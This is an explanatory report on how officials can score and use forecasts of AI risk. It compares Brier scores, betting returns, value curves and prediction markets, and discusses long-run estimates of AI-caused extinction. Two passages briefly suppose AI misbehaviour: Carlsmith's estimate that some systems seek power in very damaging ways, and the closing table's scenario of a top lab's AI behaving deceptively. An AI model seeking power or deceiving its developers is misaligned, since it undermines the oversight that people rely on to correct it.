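*The Met Office Weather Game* (2019), a randomised online game that Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran for the UK's weather service, compared ways of presenting probabilities but did not test betting returns. A ministry could cheaply compare betting returns with skill scores by showing each to half its officials and asking both groups which forecaster they would hire.

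### Arguments for betting language

Most officials understand a 4.5% return, but few know what a Brier skill score of 0.11 means. Expressing skill as a return also shows that a forecast must beat a baseline, because every bet needs someone on the other side.

Betting also holds forecasters to account. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Left Breakthrough to Work on Climate Prediction Markets* quotes an argument by the researchers Mark Roulston and Kim Kaivanto that providers gain more from improving their presentation than their accuracy when users can't check their track records. Most providers selling AI forecasts for 2040 have no track record that users can check. Having to stake money on questions that resolve sooner would give them a reason to be accurate.

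The same game can test an official estimate. Suppose the government had published a 10% risk for every sector-month before A's record began. If that was right every time, A's bets were fair, and A's capital should have stayed at one unit on average. The chance that it would reach 82 was then at most 1 in 82, because otherwise the average would have been above one. A's winnings are therefore strong evidence against a flat 10%, but not evidence that A's own probabilities are right. Kumon, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting*, use a bettor's capital as a statistical test in this way, with the chance of rain as their main example.

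Betting returns also penalize overconfidence. If A had forecast 0% instead of 5% in the 80 quieter sector-months, its Brier skill score would have fallen only from 0.11 to 0.09, but the player would have lost everything at the first incident in those months, having staked nothing on it. If A had exaggerated at both ends, forecasting 60% and 1%, one unit would have shrunk to 0.08.

The log score also penalizes an underestimate of a rare event more than an overestimate of similar size. Roulston and Smith compare forecasts of 5% and 47.5% for an event whose true probability is 25%. The 5% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but a player who bets using the 47.5% forecast against a house that sets its odds using the 5% forecast can expect to gain about 12% a round. The log score therefore ranks the 47.5% forecast higher, which is sensible for an official worried about missing an attack.

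The penalty can also be too harsh. One careless 0% among a hundred forecasts ruins the whole record if the event happens, however good the other 99 were. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities unless the event is impossible.

### Arguments against it

The betting return doesn't measure how much money an official saves by using the forecasts. A's forecasts return 4.5% a round whoever uses them, but only one of the three officials in the cost-loss example saved money with them. Roulston and Smith explain that the two measures differ because a gambler can split a stake in any proportion, while most officials must either protect or not. A council that can grit a third of its roads is closer to the gambler's position. Terrado and colleagues likewise warn that a company can't treat the app's returns as its own profits.

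Compounding makes small differences in skill look enormous. In *Ensemble prediction*, Palmer, Buizza and colleagues played the game with Heathrow temperatures seven days ahead. The house set odds from a single high-resolution forecast and its usual errors, and the player bet on probabilities from an ensemble of runs. After a year, £1 had become more than £10^30. The daily return was about 21%, a real advantage but not an astronomical one. Smith, Broecker and colleagues reported a daily interest rate in their lecture *Identifying Information-rich Forecasts* (2005) because the total returns "can be rather large". They noted that 10% a day for a year multiplies money by about 10^15.

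Officials should therefore hear the rate per round and never the final sum. Even the rate can mislead, since people may compare 4.5% a round with the annual interest on a savings account. Bits avoid this problem because they add instead of multiplying. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025) recommends scoring an American forecasting contest by the bits each player gains over a baseline, partly so that organisers can combine scores for different kinds of weather. But bits are less familiar than betting returns, and familiarity is the main reason for using the game.

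AI forecasts also offer few rounds. A player with A's advantage and one round a year would take about 16 years to double their money. In *Small-number statistics, Common Sense, and Profit*, Jarman and Smith simulated 2,048 people who each bet once a year on the number of Atlantic hurricanes. The bettors used an imperfect forecast whose advantage, in the illustrated case, was 0.066 bits, close to A's 0.064. About nine in ten were ahead after some 15 years, long before anyone could have shown that the forecast was skilful. Jarman and Smith argue that someone who believes in a forecast may reasonably use it without waiting for proof. That is good advice if the belief is right, but their simulation assumed that the forecast was skilful, and an AI ministry would not know whether its own forecast was.

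Finally, reinvestment makes no sense after a catastrophe. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 0.3% a year, which the player estimates correctly, while the house estimates 0.1%. The player loses about 0.2% of their capital in every year without a disaster and triples it in the year one happens. After 50 years without a disaster, the player has lost nearly 10% despite being the better forecaster. When the disaster comes, the house may no longer exist to pay the winnings, and the player may not be alive to collect them.

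### Prediction markets on disasters

Prediction markets apply the same idea with real opponents. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 15 cents roughly means a 15% chance. The traders' offers set the price, so there is no house forecast. Atmos' *The Climate Casino* quotes a Kalshi manager who makes this distinction, calling the exchange "a financial exchange, not a betting house".

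A market price suits policymakers in some ways, because it is one number, it moves as news arrives, and traders lose money when they are wrong. Disaster markets have also become large. According to E&E News' *You can bet on climate disasters. Business is booming*, traders exchanged $239 million in one year on Kalshi's climate markets, which include bets on whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the United States.

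*A market mechanism for synthesizing predictions of physical climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2026) describes markets in which teams of experts use credits to trade on rainfall, crop yields and hurricanes up to 18 months ahead. The results were consistent with good calibration. The sponsor of such a market doesn't have to choose a forecaster in advance, which helps when no forecaster has a long record. A safety institute could run the same kind of market on AI incidents in the next year, since there would be enough outcomes to check the forecasts.

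### The Policy Analysis Market

Governments have good reason to be careful about betting on harm. In 2000, a manager at the US National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, to fund work on prediction markets, according to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. One result was the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let people trade on events in the Middle East. Its website suggested contracts on the overthrow of the King of Jordan, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, according to a 2003 press release by Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*. A trial was due to begin on 1 August 2003.

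On 28 July, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan held a press conference to attack the project. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) reports that newspapers called it "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque" the next day, and that the government cancelled it the same day. Wyden told reporters that trading on corn futures was "morally fine" but trading on terrorism was "morally over the line" (MSNBC, 2003).

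DARPA's cancellation statement, which beSpacific quotes, still described such markets as "often better than expert opinions". The objection was to profiting from deaths, and evidence of accuracy could not have answered it.

An AI agency that announced its "winnings" on hospital attacks would risk the same reaction, even if the money were imaginary, because the biggest payouts in A's game come in the months when people are harmed. Weather roulette is safer than a market because it replays old forecasts and nobody collects any money, but an official explaining it to a parliament should probably use rainfall as the example.

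### Why markets misprice rare and distant events

Suppose an event has a 0.3% chance of happening within a year, and traders can earn 4% interest in a bank over that time. A trader who knows the true chance would pay at most 95.9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen (0.997/1.04). If enthusiasts push the price of "yes" up to 4 cents, "no" costs 96 cents, and the trader has no reason to buy it. The market's implied probability can therefore stay at 4%, more than ten times the true chance.

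A long wait for the payout makes this worse. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if AI has caused a disaster by then, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it hasn't. At 4% interest, a dollar in 24 years is worth 39 cents today. Someone certain of a disaster would pay at most 39 cents for "yes", and someone certain there will be none would pay the same for "no". Together they offer 78 cents, but the exchange needs $1 to cover the payout, so even two people in total disagreement would not trade. Paying interest on stakes would remove much of this problem.

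Other distortions would remain. MSNBC reported that backers of the Policy Analysis Market hoped companies could eventually use it to hedge the risk of doing business in the Middle East. A company that buys a contract as insurance will pay more than the chance of the event justifies, which raises the price. The price of a contract on human extinction would instead be too low, because a "yes" contract pays only when nobody is alive to spend the money. A selfish trader would pay nothing for it even if extinction were likely, so an official could learn nothing about the risk from a price near zero.

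## Choosing which measure to report

Forecaster A's 100 forecasts have a Brier skill score of 0.11. They are worth 0, 0.44 and 0 to the three officials, and they turn one unit into 82 in weather roulette. Someone who saw only the skill score would think A barely better than the base rate, but would hire A at once after seeing only the betting return. All these figures are correct, but they differ because each measure weights the forecasts' potential users differently.

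### How the measures are related

Suppose many users would each lose 1 unit if an incident caught them unprotected, and their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Because the loss is 1, a user's ratio, c, is also the cost of protection. A forecaster gives a probability q, and each user protects if q is above c. If no incident occurs, users with ratios below q have spent c unnecessarily, which averages q²/2 across all users. If an incident occurs, users with ratios above q lose 1 when protection would have cost c. Their avoidable loss of 1 − c averages (1 − q)²/2 across all users.

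These totals are half the squared gaps in the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice what the crowd loses by not having perfect forecasts. The factor of two cancels in the skill score, so the skill score is the crowd's total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save it. Allan Murphy found this relation in 1966. Palmer and Richardson illustrate it with a related skill score that covers many rainfall thresholds at once. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with a score of 0.2 would save it €20 billion.

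The relation holds for A. A's forecasts save nothing for users with ratios below 0.05. Above 0.05, the saving per sector-month rises to a peak of 0.04 of the loss at a ratio of 0.10, then falls to zero at 0.30. On a graph of saving against ratio, this is a triangle 0.25 wide and 0.04 high, with an area of 0.005. Perfect forecasts save something for everyone, and their triangle is 1 wide and 0.09 high, with an area of 0.045. Dividing 0.005 by 0.045 gives 0.11, A's Brier skill score. The inspections official's ratio is 0.10, where both triangles peak, so dividing 0.04 by 0.09 gives the official's 0.44. The reporting duty (0.02) and the halt (0.50) are outside A's triangle, so A's forecasts save nothing for them.

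The log score adds up the same savings with unequal weights. Roulston and Smith show that it weights a user with ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a ratio of 0.50, 11 at 0.10, 51 at 0.02 and about 1,000 at 0.001. A's weighted savings total 0.044, or 0.064 bits after dividing by ln 2. This is A's advantage per round over the house in weather roulette, and it produces the 82-fold gain over 100 rounds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) checks the relation between weighted savings and betting returns in a simulated game. For one way of combining two forecasts, the game and the weighted sum both gave a shortfall of 0.0891 bits a round against a bettor who knew the true probabilities.

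The percentage of correct predictions fits the same scheme, because it puts all the weight on users with a ratio of 0.50. It is also the measure officials are most likely to see in work on AI. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that more than half of the relevant papers at two of the conferences used this measure. A is correct 90% of the time, but predicting "no incident" every month would also be correct 90% of the time.

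### Forecaster B

Forecaster B gives the same forecasts as A, except that B says 0% instead of 5% in the 80 quieter sector-months. A third, cautious forecaster says 10% in those months.

| Forecast for the 80 quieter months | Brier skill score | One unit becomes | Value at C/L 0.02 | Value at C/L 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (A) | 0.11 | 82 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0% (B) | 0.09 | 0 | −1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% (cautious) | 0.09 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

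The zeros barely change the skill score, but they ruin the bettor. The official with the reporting duty, whose ratio is 0.02, also does badly by trusting B. Trusting B leads to an average expense of 0.044 of the loss per sector-month, compared with 0.020 for imposing the duty every month.

The Brier skill score barely reflects the harm from B's zeros because they hurt only users with ratios below 0.05, who are a twentieth of the evenly spread users. The log score gives these users weight that grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero, so the weighted harm is infinite, which is why the bettor is ruined.

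B and the cautious forecaster have identical Brier scores because both are off by 5 points in the same months, but their errors harm different officials. An official with a ratio of 0.02 makes the same decisions with the cautious forecasts as with A's. An official with a ratio of 0.08 protects every month, including the quieter ones when it isn't worth the money, and loses all the benefit of A's forecasts.

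When a harm is grave and guarding against it costs little, understating its probability can therefore do far more damage than overstating it, even though the Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally. In the scenario where AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, rounding the median expert's forecast of a 1.25% annual epidemic risk to zero would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.00016. But a government that dropped the biological safeguards as a result would give up benefits worth about $12 billion a year.

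CAWCR suggests that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would be very harmful, as with fog at airports. This is poor advice for a forecaster with more than one user. The cautious forecaster is no more useful than A to the official at 0.02 and leaves the official at 0.08 worse off. It is better to report an honest 5% and let the official at 0.02 act on it.

An official with cheap protection should also check how often the event happened after the forecaster's lowest forecasts. It happened after 4 of B's 80 forecasts of 0%, so the official can read B's 0% as 5%. This check is unreliable on a short record, because even if the true risk is 5% a month, 13 months without an event are more likely than not.

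The log score has its own problem with zeros, because B's result depends on the value the assessor replaces them with. If the assessor replaces each 0% with 1%, a player who bets with B's forecasts ends with 3 units. With 0.1%, the player ends with 0.0006. Tammet and colleagues use one in a million, which would leave the player with almost nothing. An assessor should choose this replacement value, or floor, before seeing the results and publish it with the score. No official has a cost-loss ratio of one in a million for a reporting duty, so a floor near the lowest ratio that any user plausibly has is sensible.

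### When one forecaster is better for everyone

The choice of measure doesn't always matter. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes the Murphy diagram, which plots what a forecaster's users waste on average at every cost-loss ratio. If one forecaster's curve is never higher than another's, the first dominates the second, and no proper scoring rule can rank the second higher. A dominates B, because users with ratios below 0.05 do better with A and everyone else does equally well with either. A also dominates the cautious forecaster.

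B's curve and the cautious forecaster's curve cross. Users with ratios below 0.05 should prefer the cautious forecaster, users between 0.05 and 0.10 should prefer B, and the rest have no reason to prefer either. Whichever score a funder uses to rank the two, the funder is deciding whose losses matter more.

Reporting results at a single cost ratio can also hide a difference between two forecasters. Tammet and colleagues compared formulas for combining two estimates of the chance that an answer is faulty. When a human review cost half as much as releasing a faulty answer, four of the formulas sent the same answers for review. When a review cost a fifth as much, one of the four had an avoidable expense of 0.182 per answer, against a minimum of 0.165.

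### A single number depends on the assumed users

Officials like a single number, but Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, found that collapsing the value curve into one gives results that depend "very strongly" on the assumed mix of users. The three forecasters show how strongly. Each figure below is the group's total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save it:

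| Users' cost-loss ratios | A | B | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 (Brier skill score) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Evenly from 0.01 to 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Evenly from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 | −0.59 | 0 |

The middle row covers the ratios that Richardson cites for raisin growers, orchards, airlines and road gritting. A looks almost three times as good there as on the usual skill score. B beats the cautious forecaster in that row but does far worse in the last row.

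Flores and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted average when an official knows only roughly what protection costs. The assessor picks the plausible range of ratios and moves any forecast outside the range to its nearest end. The assessor then calculates the Brier score as usual and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. Their example is breast cancer prevention, where guidelines disagree on whether to offer the drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared four models that predict a patient's risk. One had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the others' 0.0263, yet it was the best between 1.66% and 3%, with an average waste about 18% lower. A hospital that chose a model by its overall Brier score would have rejected this one.

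The range has to come from the costs and losses, because a forecaster who chose it after seeing the results could pick one that makes their forecasts look good. Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, proposed a more general score that works with any distribution of users, but few agencies know how their users' costs are distributed.

Rare events make the problem worse. Richardson's heavy-rain forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06 and a maximum value of about 0.6. Their ROC skill score, which depends only on how well the forecasts separate days with heavy rain from days without, was 0.65. Because real cost-loss ratios are mostly low, Richardson suggests treating the Brier and ROC skill scores as rough lower and upper bounds on the value of forecasts.

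The bounds for A, 0.11 and 0.44, describe its value to the inspections official better than 0.11 alone does. But they are not limits for every user, since A has no value at a ratio of 0.02. The ROC skill score is also unaffected by calibration. It is 0.44 for A, B and the cautious forecaster, and it stays at 0.44 when A exaggerates. Wilks argues that the ROC curve therefore reflects potential skill, which users get only if somebody corrects the probabilities.

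### Returns depend on how the player bets

A betting return depends on the player's staking rule as well as the house's odds. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50%, and a forecaster says 90%, which is further from the truth than the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this forecaster can still profit by buying a contract on the event at 50 cents. The contract pays 60 cents on average, a return of 20%. In weather roulette, the same forecaster would put 90% of their capital on the event and 10% against it, and would lose about 25% of their capital per round in the long run.

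Gu and colleagues prove that every proper scoring rule has a matching betting strategy. A forecaster who beats the market on that score can expect to profit from the strategy if the market is liquid enough. For the Brier score, the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. Weather roulette matches the log score, so a good return there is evidence of a good log score, but a good return from some other staking rule may not be evidence of skill.

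Rankings of AI forecasters have this problem. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested language models that have since been superseded on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. In each market they staked a dollar on the side that looked like the better bet given the model's forecast. Among the five models they highlight, Grok-4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on returns, while Claude Sonnet 4 came third on the Brier score, first on calibration and second on returns. The gaps in returns were mostly within the margins of error, so their order is weak evidence for a funder choosing between models. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, slightly better than the market's, but its bets returned only 94 cents per dollar.

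### Matching the measure to the reader

A funder comparing forecasters needs a measure that doesn't depend on any one official's costs. The Brier skill score is the best starting point if all the forecasters answered the same questions and the funder chose the reference forecast in advance. The funder should also report the log score to catch forecasters like B, and check the Murphy diagram if the two scores rank the forecasters differently.

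An official with a known decision should skip the skill scores and ask how much money or how many lives the forecasts would have saved at the official's own ratio. Two variations need a different calculation:

- **A fixed budget.** An agency that can afford exactly 20 inspections needs only a ranking of the sector-months. A, B and the cautious forecaster are equally good for this purpose, because each would send the inspectors to the same 20 sector-months and find six incidents.
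- **A choice of how much to protect.** Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, show that a user whose protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents should prepare for the 90th percentile of the forecast. A police force with that ratio should plan for a level of cybercrime that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded. The accuracy of a panel's median forecast would tell it little.

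The value curve is the most honest measure to report to a mixed audience, because readers can find their own position on it. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* plots the curve for a recent winter alongside the curve from 20 years earlier, so users can see how much they have gained. For people who won't read a graph, a report can include a table of three or four typical users, like A's three officials. A return per round can help show that A beats the base rate, as long as readers don't mistake it for the users' savings.

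An official can't use any of the three measures to judge a forecast of a single unrepeatable event. In any one of the quieter months there was a 95% chance of no incident, and when none occurred, B's forecast of 0% scored better than A's 5%. A single outcome will therefore usually favour B, the worse forecaster. The official can instead compare the forecast probability with the break-even probability for the policy under consideration.

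| Reader | What to report | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Funder comparing forecasters | Brier skill score against a reference chosen in advance, with the log score and its floor | The Brier score barely penalizes false zeros |
| Official with a known decision | Money or lives saved at the official's own cost-loss ratio | The result may not hold if costs change |
| Mixed audience | Value curve, or a table of typical users; return per round as an illustration | A single number hides who gains and who loses |
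| Official facing a single unrepeatable event | Forecast probability next to the break-even probability, with the forecaster's record on related questions | The record may not carry over to the new event |

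## Forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened

None of the three measures works for a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a base rate, and the rate of past AI-caused extinctions is zero. A reference forecast of 0% gets a perfect score as long as humanity survives, so the formula divides by zero. Relative economic value also divides by zero, because even perfect foresight saves nothing when the event never happens. In weather roulette, the house would have to offer infinite odds on extinction, and the only round would last until 2100.

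Using a different reference forecast, such as 1%, wouldn't help. If humanity survives the century, a forecast of 0.01% will score better than one of 3%, whichever was more reasonable. Extinction would leave nobody to score either forecast. Survivors could score a forecast of a smaller catastrophe, but only after it happened or after decades of waiting.

### The tournament's long-run estimates

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

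| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

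The organisers couldn't pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so they paid them for accurately predicting one another's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had discussed this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a substitute for feedback that arrives too late. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this task put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below the medians for their full groups. But superforecasters outperformed experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their advantage may not reflect better judgment about AI.

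Officials cannot settle the question of extinction risk by following the forecasters who did best on near-term questions, because those forecasters disagreed about it. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and views on any long-run risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The short-range questions may also have had little to do with the dispute. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters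 gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Analysts already use these unscored forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report on whether faster science is worth its dangers, treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes but warns that the tournament's forecasts may be wrong.

### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials should ignore these probabilities. They first argue that a legitimate state owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, so a government that bans open releases of AI models because of a 10% chance of extinction must be able to explain the 10%. They know of only three ways to justify a probability, and they argue that none works for extinction from AI.

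One way to forecast a catastrophe that has never happened is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents, but they cannot learn from these comparisons whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to forecast an unprecedented catastrophe is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture. AI has no equivalent, but Hadshar's post cites the closest attempt, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: that powerful planning systems become feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to use them (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build (40%) and that some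 systems seek power in very damaging ways (65%). The product is about 14%, but each input is a judgment.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters gave probabilities too close to zero to see on a graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't settle who is right about tiny probabilities, because it contains too little evidence about them. They imagine forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for F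 to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

These figures are large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggerated forecasts of rare events can therefore be detected in principle. The objection still holds for AI, because nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about rare, independent AI disasters, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to extinction.

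Narayanan and Kapoor also think the guesses are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the log score penalizes low forecasts so heavily when the event happens that an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of a range. This last point is weak because, as a footnote to their essay says, a proper score rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, should report about 1%. That is a hundred times the most likely value, but it is the right number for calculating an expected loss.

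They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### How well the replies hold up

Officials already act on risks that have no record. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to the essay with the example of nuclear escalation, which forecasters must judge from one wartime use and several close calls. She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

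The Ukraine example doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because they accept forecasts of events that have comparable cases and resolve soon. Nuclear war is a better comparison, but governments work to prevent it without agreeing on its probability, so it supports acting under uncertainty more than using a numerical forecast.

A better reply is that a ministry that declines a safeguard also assumes a probability, because it is acting as though the risk were below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself an unscorable forecast about the same event. Hickman asks "by how much?", and a reader commenting on the essay observed that uncertainty applies to both sides. This reply undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that restrictions are harmful, but it doesn't remove the duty to justify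 coercion. Their argument is therefore still strong against a ban on open models, but much weaker against paying for safety tests, which restricts nobody's freedom.

Hickman also argues that disagreements are easier to see when people state their views in numbers rather than words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, and giving the number made it clear how odd that label was.

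Numbers can also expose contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, as one of Hickman's examples does by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the sceptic's overall risk can't be as low as one in a million.

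People without practice can give almost meaningless numbers. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected. That is plausible, because most had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could change their estimates a lot.

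The least disputed reply is that forecasters can be scored on their predictions of nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that milestones are worth forecasting if the questions are precise. But the tournament gives no reason to think that the forecasters who score well on milestones are the ones who are right about extinction. Officials should use milestones as warnings, not to choose whose extinction estimate to believe.

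### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and averts a fifth of a $1 trillion loss. Under the cost-loss model, it is worth buying if the annual chance of the loss exceeds 0.5%. If two advisers disagree about that chance, their disagreement matters only if one estimate is above 0.5% and the other is below. The official should decline the measure if they say 0.1% and 0.3%, and buy it if they say 2% and 20%, without needing to find out who is right in either case.

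The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a later project that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. One sceptic argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity call for the same response, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Similarly, superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave estimates of extinction risk that differed about eightfold, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing extinction.

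The probability and the cost must cover the same period. An annual chance of 0.5% adds up to 32% over the 78 years from the tournament to the end of 2100, so an expert's forecast of 12% by 2100 is well below that threshold. Spread evenly over those years, the median forecast of an AI catastrophe is 0.03% a year for superforecasters and 0.16% for AI experts.

Real catastrophes of this kind would cost far more than $1 trillion. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. At $1.3 million per life, the lowest value Righetti lists, their deaths would be a loss of about $1 quadrillion. For measures that avert a fifth of that loss:

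| Annual cost | Break-even annual chance | Worth it at superforecasters' 0.03%? | Worth it at experts' 0.16%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0005% | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | No | No |

The choice of forecaster matters only in the middle row. It matters less for a decision about the next few years, because neither group expected much of the risk to come before 2030. Their forecasts for 2030 imply an annual risk of about 0.001% for superforecasters and just over 0.04% for experts. Either rate would justify buying the $1 billion measure but not the $100 billion one.

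The table also assumes that the measures work. A $1 billion measure that averted only 0.2% of the loss would be worth buying if the experts' long-run figure is right, but not if the superforecasters' is. Officials may learn more by asking how well a measure works than by asking for another forecast of catastrophe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that AI has no clear baseline without safety measures, since companies make their products controllable anyway. An official can use current policy as the baseline and ask what one additional measure would change.

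*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI as a whole, to work out what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth that AI could bring.

### A range by group, with reasons

When the estimates fall on both sides of the line, an official needs to know who gave them and why they differ. The groups and the questions vary a lot:

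| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% |
| The philosopher Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | 70% |

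The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had chosen to attend, and their 70% was conditional on nobody slowing AI down, so an official shouldn't average it with the other figures.

Selection also affects the expert estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on extinction risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make experts more worried, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them.

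The Forecasting Research Institute's later project examined why sceptical and worried forecasters disagreed. After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100.

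The two groups differed on what would follow. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the history of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

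This is more useful to an official planning for the next decade than the two medians alone, because it shows that the dispute is largely about speed and that evidence of fast or slow change will bear on it.

### Indicators that forecasters can score

McCaslin and colleagues measured how much particular events would change people's extinction estimates. Superforecasters in their study started from an average of 0.25% and experts from 16.8%. The table multiplies those averages by each group's average relative change, which gives only a rough idea of the new estimates:

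| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters' 0.25% becomes | Experts' 16.8% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems bar many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 3.4% | 32% |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 0.8% | 18% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 0.6% | 20% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 0.5% | 13% |

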